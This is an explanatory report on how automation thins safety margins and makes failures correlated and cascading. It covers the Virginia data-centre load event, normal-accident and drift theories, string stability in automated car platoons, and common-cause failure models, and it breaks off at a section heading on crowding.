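# Automation, Lost Safety Margins and Failures That Spread

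## Safety margins, coupling and the two ways many machines fail at once

Automated systems often operate with less spare distance, time or capacity than people keep when doing the same work, and many share the same software or settings. Safety researchers have argued since the 1980s that tightly linked technology lets small faults grow into large accidents. If thousands of machines follow the same rules, a single event can stop them all at once, and their loss can cause failures in other machines that the event did not directly affect.

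Both happened in northern Virginia on the morning of 22 July 2026. A high-voltage line broke down, and protective equipment correctly took it out of service. Data centres in the area reacted to the disturbance by switching to their own backup power, so the grid lost 2,970 megawatts of demand at once. That loss raised the voltage, which made a further 1,099 megawatts of data centres switch over, according to *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* on PJM Inside Lines, the grid operator's news site. The first data centres all responded to the same disturbance, and their leaving the grid then caused the later ones to leave. Engineers, sociologists and economists have studied whether automation makes such events more common or more severe than they would be with people in charge.

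### Terms

A safety margin is the distance, time or spare capacity between normal operation and failure. Someone who leaves for the station 15 minutes early has a 15-minute margin against missing the train. Slack is margin that nobody designed in. It exists because human operators are slow, cautious or different from one another. When a guard sees a passenger running and holds the doors for a few seconds, those seconds are slack because they aren't in the timetable.

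Coupling is the degree to which a change in one unit quickly forces a change in others. Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, describe a large American hospital where coupling became extreme. Surgeons were finishing a routine operation, but the recovery room had no space for the patient. A second patient, who should have gone straight to intensive care, was in the recovery room because a third patient occupied the intensive-care bed. The third patient was well enough for an ordinary ward, but a fourth occupied the ward bed. The fourth was ready to go home, and the operating theatre was held up because the relative collecting him was late. One empty bed anywhere along the chain would have ended the delay there, but the hospital had been full for weeks.

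Correlated failure means that several units fail together more often than they would by chance, usually because they share a cause. A common cause is one event, fault or setting that directly makes many units fail, as when a power cut stops every lift in a building. In a cascade, each failure makes further failures more likely. If one lift breaks down, its passengers crowd into the others, and any that are overloaded stop too.

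Amplification is the growth of a disturbance as it passes from one unit to the next. In a line of traffic, for example, the first driver eases off the accelerator, the driver behind brakes gently, the next brakes harder, and a car far back stops. Amplification can happen in this way without any failure.

Monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model, software or settings. The word comes from farming, where one blight can destroy a region's crop if it has planted a single variety of potato. Shalin Savalia, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, sees the same problem in data centres. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Savalia writes that companies copied reference designs from campus to campus, and the campuses disconnected from the grid together, although no individual setting was wrong.

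Correlation can make many machines fail at once without changing the average number of failures. Suppose each of 100 machines fails on one day in 100. If they fail independently, one failure a day is typical, and ten on the same day practically never happen. If a single shared fault causes every failure, all 100 machines fail on one day in 100 and none fail on the other 99. Both fleets average one failure a day, and each machine's own reliability record looks the same in both. A repair crew sized for that average could cope with the independent failures but would be far too small to handle 100 at once.

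### What people leave spare, and when they fail together

People respond differently to the same situation, which makes it less likely that one bad instruction has the same effect everywhere. Drivers brake at different moments and leave different gaps, and traders draw opposite conclusions from the same news. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, observed that workers practically never follow rules to the letter, even in nuclear plants, because whoever wrote the rules could not foresee every local circumstance. Following the rules exactly can disrupt work so much that civil servants can use it as a form of strike.

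Delay also helps. If a mistaken order takes an hour to carry out, a colleague has an hour to notice the mistake and stop it. Cook and Rasmussen report that hospital staff under pressure also keep some slack by hiding free beds, for example by falsely claiming that a bed is still being cleaned. This protects one unit against a surge in patients, but it also helps keep the hospital as a whole full.

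Failures can also spread among people. In a bank run, depositors withdraw their money because others are doing so, and a bank that could have met ordinary demand runs out of cash. Stop-and-go waves form on crowded motorways even when the drivers share no software. Slow human reactions are sometimes a hazard too. When a damaged power line in the eastern United States caused six faults within 82 seconds in July 2024, protective equipment cleared each of them in 42 to 66 milliseconds, according to Power Magazine. A person needs longer than that to notice a fault. Automated systems should therefore be compared with people as they actually behave, including when they panic or brake late.

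### The claim in four premises

The claim that automation makes failures simultaneous and self-spreading rests on four premises:

1. Automation makes thinner safety margins possible, and profitable.
2. Operators take the gain as extra output and not as extra safety.
3. Thin margins pass disturbances on, where wider ones would absorb them.
4. Identical agents fail at the same moment.

An automated system that reacts faster than a human driver can make a road safer or let it carry more traffic. At 30 metres per second, about 108 kilometres an hour, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react covers 45 metres before starting to brake. An automated system that needs 0.2 seconds covers 6 metres, a saving of 39. If the car keeps its old following distance, the whole saving is extra safety. If it follows 39 metres closer, the road carries more traffic, and the system has the same distance left after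 reacting as the human driver had before. But a human who has to take over when the system fails has 39 metres less than a human driver used to have.

The premise about thin margins and the premise about identical agents can each be true without the other. A fleet of cautious machines with wide gaps between them can still stop in the same second if they all contain the same software fault. The hospital had no identical agents, since its patients, nurses and surgeons had different roles, but a delay still spread from the ward to the operating theatre. When both conditions hold, they reinforce each other, because a common cause removes many units at once and thin margins then have to absorb a large shock, which is roughly what happened in Virginia.

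Whether disturbances spread and whether copies fail together are questions for mathematics and measurement. The older arguments are about the first two premises on the list and come mostly from the study of industrial accidents.

### Tight coupling and what it saves

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed Normal Accident Theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and summarises it in the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*. The theory classifies systems by their interactive complexity, which is the potential for parts to affect each other in unplanned ways, and by their coupling. In a tightly coupled system, processing cannot be delayed, the steps have a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and the only buffers are those that designers put in. In a loosely coupled system, buffers and substitutes are often "fortuitously available", which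 is close to what this report calls slack.

A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple enough that people can understand a failure there. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, several small faults can combine in a way that confuses the operators and can spread before anybody has worked out what is going on. The accident at Three Mile Island involved four failures, any one of which staff could easily have handled on its own. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Perrow calls such accidents normal because they are an inescapable property of the system, though they may be very rare.

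Tightly coupled systems are connected to automation by the reason people build them. Perrow says the reason is economy, because tight coupling can give the cheapest operation and the highest throughput. American power companies took a reactor design from the navy and scaled it up to save money, while Canadian reactors were far less efficient, though reportedly more forgiving. Cook and Rasmussen describe a similar change in hospitals, where loose links between departments used to absorb surges in demand. Computerized information systems and new management techniques reduced inefficiency but also removed those buffers. A full hospital spreads its fixed costs over more patients, so its finances may improve as long as nothing goes badly wrong.

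Technology can also loosen coupling, so automation allows thin safety margins but does not require them. Perrow notes that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once controllers could enforce separation rules and assign aircraft to narrow lanes, and that almost all systems that began as both complex and tightly coupled have since become simpler or more loosely coupled.

The main objection to Perrow came from researchers who studied what they called high-reliability organisations. They looked at two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams, and concluded that organisations doing such hazardous work can have very few accidents. They credited training, constant learning, redundancy and a shared commitment to safety, which would mean that tight coupling is dangerous only when an organisation is careless.

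Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reject that conclusion because they think the systems in these studies were not tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with carefully limited handovers, and it keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or divert the plane. But they also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because the only remedy he considered was redundancy, which adds complexity, whereas engineers can also remove a hazard or decouple the parts.

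Both criticisms are persuasive, and together they make the high-reliability studies evidence about safety margins. The organisations that avoided accidents had room to recover from mistakes, and they kept it even though it reduced their throughput. This suggests that organisations can refuse to run on thin margins, at least where safety is their main purpose, which it is not for most businesses.

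### Who takes the gain

Rasmussen gives the best-known account of what happens to a margin in those businesses. He pictures an organisation as a point moving inside a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Management pushes the point away from economic failure, while staff push it away from unacceptable workload by looking for easier ways to do the job. Together, these pressures move it toward the safety boundary even if nobody intends this, and everyday variation in how people work gives it many chances to move.

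A hazardous plant can lose its safety margin without anyone noticing, because it has several layers of protection and a breach of one has no immediate effect. Rasmussen gives the example of the car ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added equipment to the vessel, haulage companies routinely overloaded their trucks, the ship carried too many passengers, and managers were pressing the crew for time. People in different departments made these decisions for ordinary commercial reasons, and none of them could see the combined effect. Cook and Rasmussen add that organisations set their own limit some way inside the true safety boundary, and that this limit moves outward a little each time someone crosses it without an accident.

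The "law of stretched systems" applies the same idea to new technology. Larry Hirschhorn put it as "every system always operates at its capacity", meaning that people use any improvement to push the system back to its limit. Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, extended the law to the pace and intensity of work, and illustrated it with a study of military equipment in the Gulf War. Designers had meant the equipment to reduce fatigue and simplify tasks, but commanders used it to demand that operators do more, faster and in more complicated ways. One possible reason, given in *Resilience* (2026), a paper on volatile systems, is that organisations lack adequate measures of resilience, so they tend to move resources from resilience to performance.

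Economists and psychologists have studied a version of this in individuals, which they call risk compensation. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had offset the benefit of compulsory car safety equipment by driving more dangerously. Rasmussen cites research that found compensation after the introduction of anti-lock brakes and separate cycle paths. The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further and proposed that people adjust their behaviour to keep perceived risk steady. The evidence is mixed, and later research on seat-belt laws has mostly found that they save lives on balance, with little or no offset. Rasmussen doubted that people track anything as abstract as risk, and thought it more likely that they respond to how close they feel to losing control.

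If a driver with better brakes goes faster until the car feels as it did before, safety depends on what happens at the limit of control. Rasmussen warns that better equipment can leave people less safe if it makes the loss of control more sudden or leaves less room to recover.

Less of this is established than the word "law" implies. Much of the support comes from case histories of accidents, and Cook and Rasmussen remarked on how few research results existed. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift, but the simulation is built on Rasmussen's assumptions, so it can only show that the drift follows from them. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) records the complaint by Terje Aven and Nancy Leveson that resilience engineering, the school of safety research to which the law belongs, misdescribes what safety managers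 already do.

Aviation is hard to reconcile with the strict version of the premise, in which operators convert every safety improvement into output. If that were true, the industry would not have become safer, but Leveson writes in *Safety-III* that treating safety as a property of the whole system has significantly reduced its accident rates. A weaker version still holds, in which operators take some of the gain as output and the share varies with regulation, competition and how clearly people can see the boundary. Rasmussen would probably have accepted this. He thought that safety campaigns can maintain a margin for as long as they keep up the pressure, and that running close to a visible boundary may be safer than requiring a large margin that erodes unseen.

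### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical theory can show what follows from a set of assumptions, such as how large a gap must be for a braking disturbance to die out along a line of identical cars. Tests with real equipment can show whether real cars meet those assumptions, which theory cannot do, and they allow a direct comparison of automated and human operation on the same road. These tests are usually short and involve few vehicles, so they rarely include the unusual fault that matters most.

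Investigations are the best source on how failures happen. An investigator with good records can establish the order of events, sometimes to the millisecond, and so tell a common cause from a cascade. But investigations start from failures, so they cannot establish failure rates. Perrow points out that investigators find conditions A and B after an accident and blame them, but nobody visits the plants that had A and B and no accident. For example, after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None led to a disaster on that scale, because other conditions, such as a dense population close by, were absent.

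Rasmussen recalls that attempts to build databases of human error struggled partly because nobody could say how many opportunities for error there had been, and an error rate can't be calculated without that number. The high-reliability researchers had a similar difficulty. One of them proposed to call an organisation reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not, a test that Dulac and colleagues think almost any surviving organisation would pass. They recommend using accident rates for a particular activity over a common period, and add that by this measure aircraft-carrier landings, a favourite example of reliability, do rather badly. Rates of very rare accidents are hard to estimate even with good statistics, because an accident that happens on average once in 30 years has a 37 per cent chance of not happening in a given 30-year period.

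Simulations and laboratory experiments, including those with AI models, avoid the shortage of real cases. A researcher can run the same scenario a thousand times, replace identical agents with varied ones, and see what changes. These experiments give a failure rate for that scenario, but researchers still have to find out how often similar scenarios occur in the real world.

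## Theory: how a braking disturbance grows along a line of automated cars

Short gaps are enough to make a line of cars amplify a disturbance. Engineers have described this process with a few equations since at least the 1970s. They can use the equations to calculate the shortest gap at which a disturbance dies out and how much that gap reduces road capacity.

### Gain and string stability

If a lead car's speed rises and falls by 1 metre per second in a regular rhythm, the car behind settles into the same rhythm, but its speed may swing by more or less than 1 metre per second. The gain is the size of the following car's swing divided by the size of the lead car's, and it depends on the frequency. A car can copy a change that takes a minute almost perfectly, but its engine and brakes are too slow to copy one that takes a tenth of a second. A real disturbance, such as a tap on the brakes,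 is a mixture of many frequencies, so engineers can predict how it will travel if they know the gain at each one.

A line of cars is string stable if the gain from each car to the next is at most 1 at every frequency. Gratzer, Thormann and colleagues call this strong string stability in *String Stable and Collision-Safe Model Predictive Platoon Control*. Weak string stability compares only the last car with the first, so it allows one car to amplify a disturbance if others shrink it again.

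Gains multiply along the line, so a gain only slightly above 1 can turn a small dip in speed into a large one. If the gain is 1.1 at some frequency and the lead car's speed dips by 1 metre per second, the dip grows to about 2.6 metres per second after 10 cars and 6.7 after 20. After 36 cars it would exceed 30 metres per second, so traffic travelling at that speed would come to a halt. With a gain of 0.9, the same dip would shrink to 0.35 metres per second after 10 cars.

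### Why a fixed distance always amplifies

A road fits the most cars when each one keeps the same short distance to the car ahead at any speed. Suppose car A slows from 30 to 20 metres per second and car B copies it exactly, half a second late. Because of the delay, B briefly travels faster than A and ends up 5 metres too close. To restore the distance, B has to drop below 20 metres per second, for example to 19 for five seconds. Car C, behind B, then faces a slowdown of 11 metres per second, compared with 10 for B, and has to drop to an even lower speed.

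A better controller cannot avoid this as long as it is linear, meaning that it doubles its correction when the error doubles, and uses only the distance to the car ahead. Seiler, Pant and Hedrick (2004), in *Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings*, proved it for identical cars as follows:

1. The spacing error is the difference between the actual distance and the desired one. Each car's error equals the error of the car ahead multiplied by T = HK/(1 + HK), where K is the controller and H describes how the car turns a command to accelerate into a change of position. The size of T at a given frequency is the gain.
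2. For extremely slow disturbances the gain is 1. If the car ahead drifts forward over several minutes, a car that holds a fixed distance has to drift forward by the same amount.
3. For extremely fast disturbances the gain falls towards 0, because a car has mass and cannot change its position instantly.
4. Position is acceleration added up twice over time. For any stable control loop with this property, a theorem of control engineering requires that ∫ ln|T(jω)| dω/ω² ≥ 0, where ω is the frequency and the integral runs from zero to infinity.
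5. The logarithm is negative where the gain is below 1 and positive where it is above 1. Fast disturbances contribute a negative area, so there must be a positive area somewhere to balance it. The gain therefore exceeds 1 at some frequency.

An engineer can move the amplification to a different frequency or spread it over a wide range of frequencies, but can't remove it. In a worked example with a standard type of controller, Seiler and colleagues found a peak gain of 1.21 per car, for disturbances that repeat about every seven seconds. Such a disturbance is 2.6 times as large after five cars and 6.7 times as large after ten. In a long enough line, either the engines and brakes of the rear cars reach their limits or cars collide.

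The proof assumes identical cars, but Middleton and Braslavsky (2010) showed in *String Instability in Classes of Linear Time Invariant Formation Control* that the disturbance generally still grows when each car has its own dynamics and controller. Their result assumes realistic limits on how quickly the cars can respond and how long their errors can last. One scheme avoided this growth by giving each car a different setting based on its place in the line, but each car had to be told its place, and errors took longer to settle as the line lengthened.

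A line of cars from ten manufacturers can amplify a braking disturbance just as a line from one manufacturer can, because the amplification comes from how the cars follow each other. Variety among manufacturers therefore gives little protection against this type of spreading, although it does help against a shared software fault. Much the same mathematics applies to supply chains, where a small change in a shop's sales can become a large swing in the factory's orders.

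A disturbance grows more slowly when cars also use information from further ahead. In an example by Middleton and Braslavsky, when cars responded only to the car in front, the frequency amplified most grew by about 11 per cent per car, or a factor of 7.6 after 20 cars. When each car also used the position of the car two places ahead, the growth was under 4 per cent per car, or a factor of 2 after 20 cars. If each car responds equally to the cars in front and behind, the growth is limited, but the line keeps oscillating for a long time.

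### How a time gap cures it

Most automated cars follow at a distance that increases with speed. The time gap, h, is the number of seconds the follower needs to cover that distance, excluding the few metres that remain when both cars are stationary. If h is 1.5 seconds, the desired distance is 15 metres shorter at 20 metres per second than at 30. When the car ahead slows from 30 to 20, a follower that copies its speed 1.5 seconds late ends up 15 metres closer and therefore at the desired distance, so it never has to drop below 20.

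The time gap h also changes the integral in the proof. For a single pair of cars, the right-hand side becomes −πh/2 instead of zero, so an equal amount of amplification no longer has to balance the attenuation. Middleton and Braslavsky found that a small time gap slows the growth and that a large enough one may stop it.

How large it has to be depends mainly on how quickly the car can carry out a command. Darbha, Konduri and Pagilla (2018), in *Benefits of V2V Communication for Autonomous and Connected Vehicles*, give the derivation for a simple linear model. Each car commands an acceleration of

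−k_v × (own speed − speed of the car ahead) − k_p × (metres too close),

where k_v and k_p are positive settings that determine how strongly it reacts. The engine and brakes deliver this acceleration with a lag τ, the time they need to reach about 63 per cent of it. The gain is at most 1 at every frequency if and only if

τ²ω⁴ + (1 − 2τG)ω² + (G² − k_v² − 2k_p) ≥ 0 for every ω, where G = k_v + hk_p.

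For very slow disturbances, ω is close to zero and only the last bracket matters. It is non-negative when

2k_v h + k_p h² ≥ 2.

This requires a strong reaction, a long time gap or some of both. A fixed distance fails in the model because h is then zero and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 2, which is impossible.

For faster disturbances, the simplest way to satisfy the inequality is to keep the middle bracket non-negative as well, which requires

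k_v + hk_p ≤ 1/(2τ).

This limits how strongly the car may react, because a car with slow brakes and a strong reaction overshoots. Multiplying both sides by 2h gives 2k_v h + 2k_p h² ≤ h/τ. The condition for slow disturbances means that the left-hand side is at least 2, so h/τ must be at least 2 and

h ≥ 2τ.

The middle bracket can also be negative if the other terms are large enough to compensate, but Darbha and colleagues show that the same limit applies in that case. Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2025), in *Parasitic Actuation Lag Limits the Minimum Employable Time Headway*, find the same limit, twice the lag, for a car that does nothing for τ seconds and then carries out the whole command at once.

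Gratzer and colleagues report that published engine lags for petrol and diesel cars are usually 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, which implies a minimum time gap of 0.4 to 0.6 seconds. For a truck with a lag of 0.5 seconds, the minimum is 1 second, or 30 metres at motorway speed. Darbha and colleagues note that at this distance the truck gets no noticeable fuel saving from the slipstream of the one ahead.

These minimums assume the best possible settings, and a car that reacts gently needs a much longer time gap. With k_v = 0.5 and k_p = 0.1, for example, the condition for slow disturbances requires a gap of 1.7 seconds, however quick the brakes are. Gratzer and colleagues found a minimum of about 1.75 seconds for one of their designs, although its lag was only 0.2 seconds.

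By the same rule, a human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and watches only the car in front would have to stay 3 seconds behind it. People rarely leave that large a gap in dense traffic, which fits the stop-and-go waves they produce, though they can partly compensate by watching the brake lights several cars ahead. An automated car that keeps the same time gap as a human driver can be more stable because its lag is shorter.

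### What the margin costs

The distance from one front bumper to the next is the length of the car ahead, plus the gap at standstill, plus the time gap multiplied by the speed. Shi and Li (2021), in *Empirical study on car-following characteristics of commercial automated vehicles*, break it down in nearly the same way. If d is the length and standstill gap together and v is the speed, one car passes a given point every h + d/v seconds, and the flow in one lane is

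3600/(h + d/v) cars an hour.

With d = 7 metres and v = 30 metres per second, a time gap of 1.5 seconds gives about 2,080 cars an hour, and 0.6 seconds gives 4,320. Shortening each gap by 27 metres more than doubles the lane's capacity. With no time gap, the formula gives over 15,000 cars an hour, which helps explain why engineers have kept returning to fixed distances.

The formula assumes a steady flow. If the line amplifies disturbances, waves form, cars spread out and capacity falls. A very short gap may therefore produce less flow than the formula predicts.

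For a car with a lag of 0.3 seconds, the limit of string stability is a gap of 0.6 seconds; at shorter gaps, a braking disturbance grows as it passes down the line. At a gap of 1.5 seconds, the same car would have 0.9 seconds to spare. If operators use the gain from automation to increase output, they will choose the 0.6-second gap.

Shi and Li suggest that carmakers choose short gaps because other drivers cut into long ones, which annoys the owner, while amplification becomes noticeable only in a line of several cars. If they are right, a short gap benefits the buyer, but the disturbance grows in the cars behind. They offer this as an explanation for the instability that road tests have found in production cars, but they had no evidence from inside the companies.

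### Radio messages and shorter gaps

Ordinary adaptive cruise control measures the distance and speed of the car ahead with sensors such as radar. In cooperative adaptive cruise control, the car ahead also transmits its acceleration by radio, so the follower can respond before the distance has noticeably changed.

Darbha and colleagues found that this lowers the minimum time gap from 2τ to 2τ/(1 + k_a), where k_a is the weight the follower gives to the transmitted acceleration. The weight has to stay below 1, so the minimum can approach τ but not reach it. Messages from the two cars ahead lower the minimum to about two-thirds of τ, and messages from the three cars ahead lower it to about half of τ.

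This table applies the flow formula and these limits to a lane moving at 30 metres per second, with cars that are 5 metres long and 2 metres apart when stationary. The last two columns give the longest lag at which the line can be string stable. With radio, a real car's lag has to be below the figure shown.

| Time gap | Distance between cars | Cars per hour | Longest lag without radio | Longest lag with radio from the car ahead |
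|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 47 m | 2,080 | 0.75 s | 1.5 s |
| 1.0 s | 32 m | 2,920 | 0.5 s | 1.0 s |
| 0.6 s | 20 m | 4,320 | 0.3 s | 0.6 s |
| 0.3 s | 11 m | 6,750 | 0.15 s | 0.3 s |

*About string stability of a vehicle chain with unidirectional controller* (2018) shows that cars still need some time gap when they receive messages from the car ahead. Messages from the leader of the line can remove that need. In the example by Seiler and colleagues, cars keeping a fixed distance had a peak gain of 0.605 instead of 1.21 when they gave equal weight to the leader and to the car directly ahead. But the leader's messages then have to reach every car past all the vehicles in between, which makes lost messages more likely. The cars also need a common system for identifying the leader and their own order.

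Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles*, accepted some amplification in order to get more cars through a green light. Their system holds a fixed distance of less than 3 metres between cars as they pull away, and each car uses messages only from the car ahead. They simulated 30 identical cars behind a leader accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, and measured how much the peak acceleration the controller demanded grew from one car to the next.

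In the version with the tightest spacing, the line stretched by at most 2.3 metres, but the peak demand grew by 3.6 per cent per car. At that rate it would double after about 20 cars and reach the limit the researchers had set for the controller. In a basic version, the peak demand grew by 1.8 per cent per car and the line stretched by 6.8 metres. Adding a time gap of only 0.05 seconds removed the growth, but the line then stretched by 17.5 metres. Such a small gap could work in the simulation because the messages also included the acceleration that the car ahead had commanded but not yet delivered, and all the cars had the same lag.

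Their remedy is to limit the length of the line. Each car adds one to the number it receives from the car ahead and transmits the result. When a car's number exceeds the maximum, it switches to an ordinary time gap, which works like a firebreak. The designers clearly traded safety margin for throughput, but they knew how fast disturbances would grow and restricted the system to short lines at low speeds.

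### When the radio link fails

A line of cars that depends on radio for its stability can become unstable within a fraction of a second of losing the signal, while the cars are still close together. Cars with a lag of 0.3 seconds and a time gap of 0.4 seconds can be string stable as long as they receive messages from the car ahead. Without the messages they need a gap of at least 0.6 seconds, so disturbances start to grow. Darbha and colleagues recount that the engineer Jeroen Ploeg noticed such instability in a platoon of only three trucks, which were about 0.35 seconds apart and had no radio link.

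Opening the gaps takes time and causes a disturbance of its own. At 30 metres per second, each car in the example has to widen the gap ahead of it by 6 metres, so the last of ten cars behind the leader has to fall back by 60 metres. If the line does this in 20 seconds, the last car travels on average 3 metres per second slower than the leader, and traffic behind it has to brake.

A human driver cannot react fast enough to replace the link. At a time gap of 0.4 seconds and a speed of 30 metres per second, the cars are 14 metres apart, including the standstill gap. A driver covers 45 metres while reacting, more than three times that distance, so if the car ahead brakes hard at the moment the automation disengages, the cars collide.

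Engineers have therefore proposed automatic fallback modes. The simplest is to return to ordinary adaptive cruise control, with its longer time gap. Ploeg and colleagues developed an intermediate step, which they called graceful degradation. When messages stop arriving, the following car uses its own sensors to estimate the acceleration of the car ahead. The estimate is less accurate than the message and arrives later, so the car needs a longer gap than with radio, but a shorter one than with ordinary adaptive cruise control.

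Other designs lengthen the gap gradually as more messages go missing, so the cars are already farther apart if the link fails completely. *Fault-Tolerance by Graceful Degradation for Car Platoons* describes a more general scheme, in which designers rank the operating modes in advance from most to least acceptable and the car always selects the best one its working equipment allows.

All of these modes need some spare distance at the moment of failure. Setting the gap at the minimum for a perfect link leaves no spare distance for switching to another mode. Delayed messages cause difficulty even when none are lost. *Benefits of V2V communication in connected and autonomous vehicles* (Ma, Pagilla and Darbha, 2024) analyses how the delay affects the minimum time gap. Massow and colleagues cite a published limit equal to the actuation lag plus the radio delay.

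The radio link also adds a common cause of failure that radar-based following does not have. Cars in dense traffic share the same channel, so if it becomes overloaded, many followers can lose their messages at once. The channel is busiest when the road is full, which is also when short gaps are most valuable. Massow and colleagues limit the traffic on the channel by having each car use messages only from the car ahead, and they suggest having the rear lights transmit data to the follower's camera as a backup.

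### What the linear theory leaves out

A linear model assumes that a car can always brake twice as hard when the error is twice as large, but real brakes have a maximum force, and controllers often have separate rules for emergencies. From tests with two production cars, Shi and Li concluded that the linear part of the system handled only a narrow range of accelerations, and that its makers relied on other mechanisms, such as emergency braking, for much of the cars' safety. A line of cars can therefore absorb small disturbances, as the theory predicts, but respond quite differently to a large one.

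The simplest models also assume that sensors measure the car ahead instantly. Processing a radar signal delays the response much as slow brakes do, so the delay can be roughly treated as extra lag. A car with an actuation lag of 0.2 seconds and a sensor delay of 0.3 seconds would then need a time gap of about 1 second, compared with 0.4 seconds for the actuation lag alone.

Most roads will carry a mix of human drivers and different automated systems for a long time. Gains still multiply in such traffic, so a few stable cars can compensate for many unstable ones. If four human drivers each amplify a disturbance by a factor of 1.1 and an automated car behind them has a gain of 0.65 at the same frequency, the disturbance leaves the group about 5 per cent smaller than it entered. Conversely, adding automated cars with a gain above 1 to a stable line can make it unstable.

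String stability is different from safety against collisions, as both Gratzer and colleagues and Massow and colleagues emphasise. Suppose again that two cars are 14 metres apart at 30 metres per second and the one in front brakes as hard as it can. If both can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the follower starts 0.2 seconds late, it uses up 6 metres of the gap and stops safely. If worn tyres limit the follower to 7 metres per second squared, it needs another 8 metres to stop, which uses up the rest of the gap. This calculation doesn't involve the gain for small disturbances.

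A line can also amplify disturbances without any collision. When a platoon simulated by Massow and colleagues made an emergency stop, the rear cars had to brake harder than the front ones until they reached their maximum braking, but none of the 2.95-metre gaps shrank by more than 1.8 metres. The researchers warn that the cars avoided colliding because they all had the same brakes. On a real road, differences in tyre grip and braking systems would determine how close the cars can safely travel, so a line of identical cars has an advantage over a mixed one in an emergency stop.

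## Theory: shared faults and overload in large groups of agents

Cars that share a software fault all have it from the start, so it does not have to travel along the line as a braking disturbance does. The mathematics of shared errors comes from statistics and reliability engineering. Economists and physicists have added models of crowding and cascades, which show how much spare capacity a large group needs.

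### Why large numbers do not average out a shared error

Suppose 100 thermometers each misread the temperature by about 1 degree. If their errors are independent, the errors mostly cancel, and the average reading is wrong by only about 0.1 degrees. But if the factory calibrated every thermometer against the same faulty reference, averaging doesn't remove the reference's error, however many thermometers there are.

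The correlation ρ measures how similar two errors are, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. If σ is the typical size (standard deviation) of one error, the variance of the sum of N errors has two parts: N variances of σ² each, and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, because every error also varies with every other. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ].

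As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero while the second stays the same. With 100 agents and a correlation of 0.3, the typical error of the average is 0.55σ, compared with 0.1σ if the agents were independent. With 10,000 agents it is still 0.55σ, so the group averages out errors no better than three or four independent agents would. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in any pair, makes the typical error of the average of 10,000 agents about ten times as large as it would be if they were independent.

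Ross, So and colleagues (2026) call ρσ² a floor in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, and have measured one among AI models in a trading task. They apply the formula only to the part of each agent's behaviour that does not correct an error. If a share worth $120 trades at $100, traders who all buy because of the $20 gap are acting alike, but they move the price towards its true value, so the formula excludes that buying. It covers the remaining behaviour, such as a shared tendency to follow recent trends.

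The floor also depends on σ. Halving the size of the agents' errors cuts σ² to a quarter, so the correlation would have to quadruple to cancel the improvement. A group of similar but accurate agents can therefore do better than a varied group of poor ones, though the similar agents' smaller errors will mostly be in the same direction.

### Backups that fail together

Engineers who design backups also have to account for shared faults. If a sensor fails 1 per cent of the time and failures are independent, three sensors all fail together once in a million. In the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, a share β of each unit's failures has a common cause and the rest are independent. If β is 0.1, a common cause disables all three sensors 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of the time, or once in a thousand.

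If the sensors failed independently, adding a fourth would make total failure 100 times rarer. When β is 0.1, adding it makes almost no difference, while halving β halves the risk. For rare failures, β is nearly equal to the correlation between two units' failures, so adding backups has the same kind of limit as adding thermometers.

In their lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a failure from the shared property that exposes several units to it. For example, if two pressure sensors share one connection to a pipe, both stop working when solids plug the connection. Units can also share software, procedures, location and maintenance staff. Better components reduce all kinds of failure, whereas separating the units or using different designs reduces only common-cause failures. Some industries avoid mixed designs because they complicate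 maintenance and give staff more opportunities for mistakes.

Engineers often have to estimate β from a checklist. The one in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and 0.5 to 5 per cent for the logic units that process their signals. An older checklist by Humphreys allows values from 0.1 to 30 per cent, and gives bad operating procedures more weight than the use of similar equipment. Both rely heavily on judgement, and Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the scores in IEC 61508 seem arbitrary.

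Nuclear power has better data on shared faults than most industries. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that when one of a pair of motor-driven pumps fails to start, the other fails from the same cause in about 1 per cent of cases. When the cause is environmental, such as debris, the figure is 3.5 per cent. Common-cause events at American reactors fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. Shared faults therefore need not become more common as an industry ages, though the counts do not establish why these fell.

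Software can be much more prone to shared failures than pumps. If every backup runs the same deterministic program on the same input, a bug triggered by that input makes them all fail, so β is 1 for that bug. A digital controller can also disable pumps and valves that have quite different functions. Ma, Zhang and colleagues recommend modelling such dependencies one by one, because a ratio estimated from hardware failures does not describe them.

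For a large fleet, the beta-factor model is often too pessimistic because it assumes that a common cause disables every unit. In a fleet of 1,000 robots, a faulty map might stop only the 50 in one district. Other models estimate separately how often two, three or more units fail together, but they need more data, and large joint failures are rare.

### Crowding and the El Farol problem

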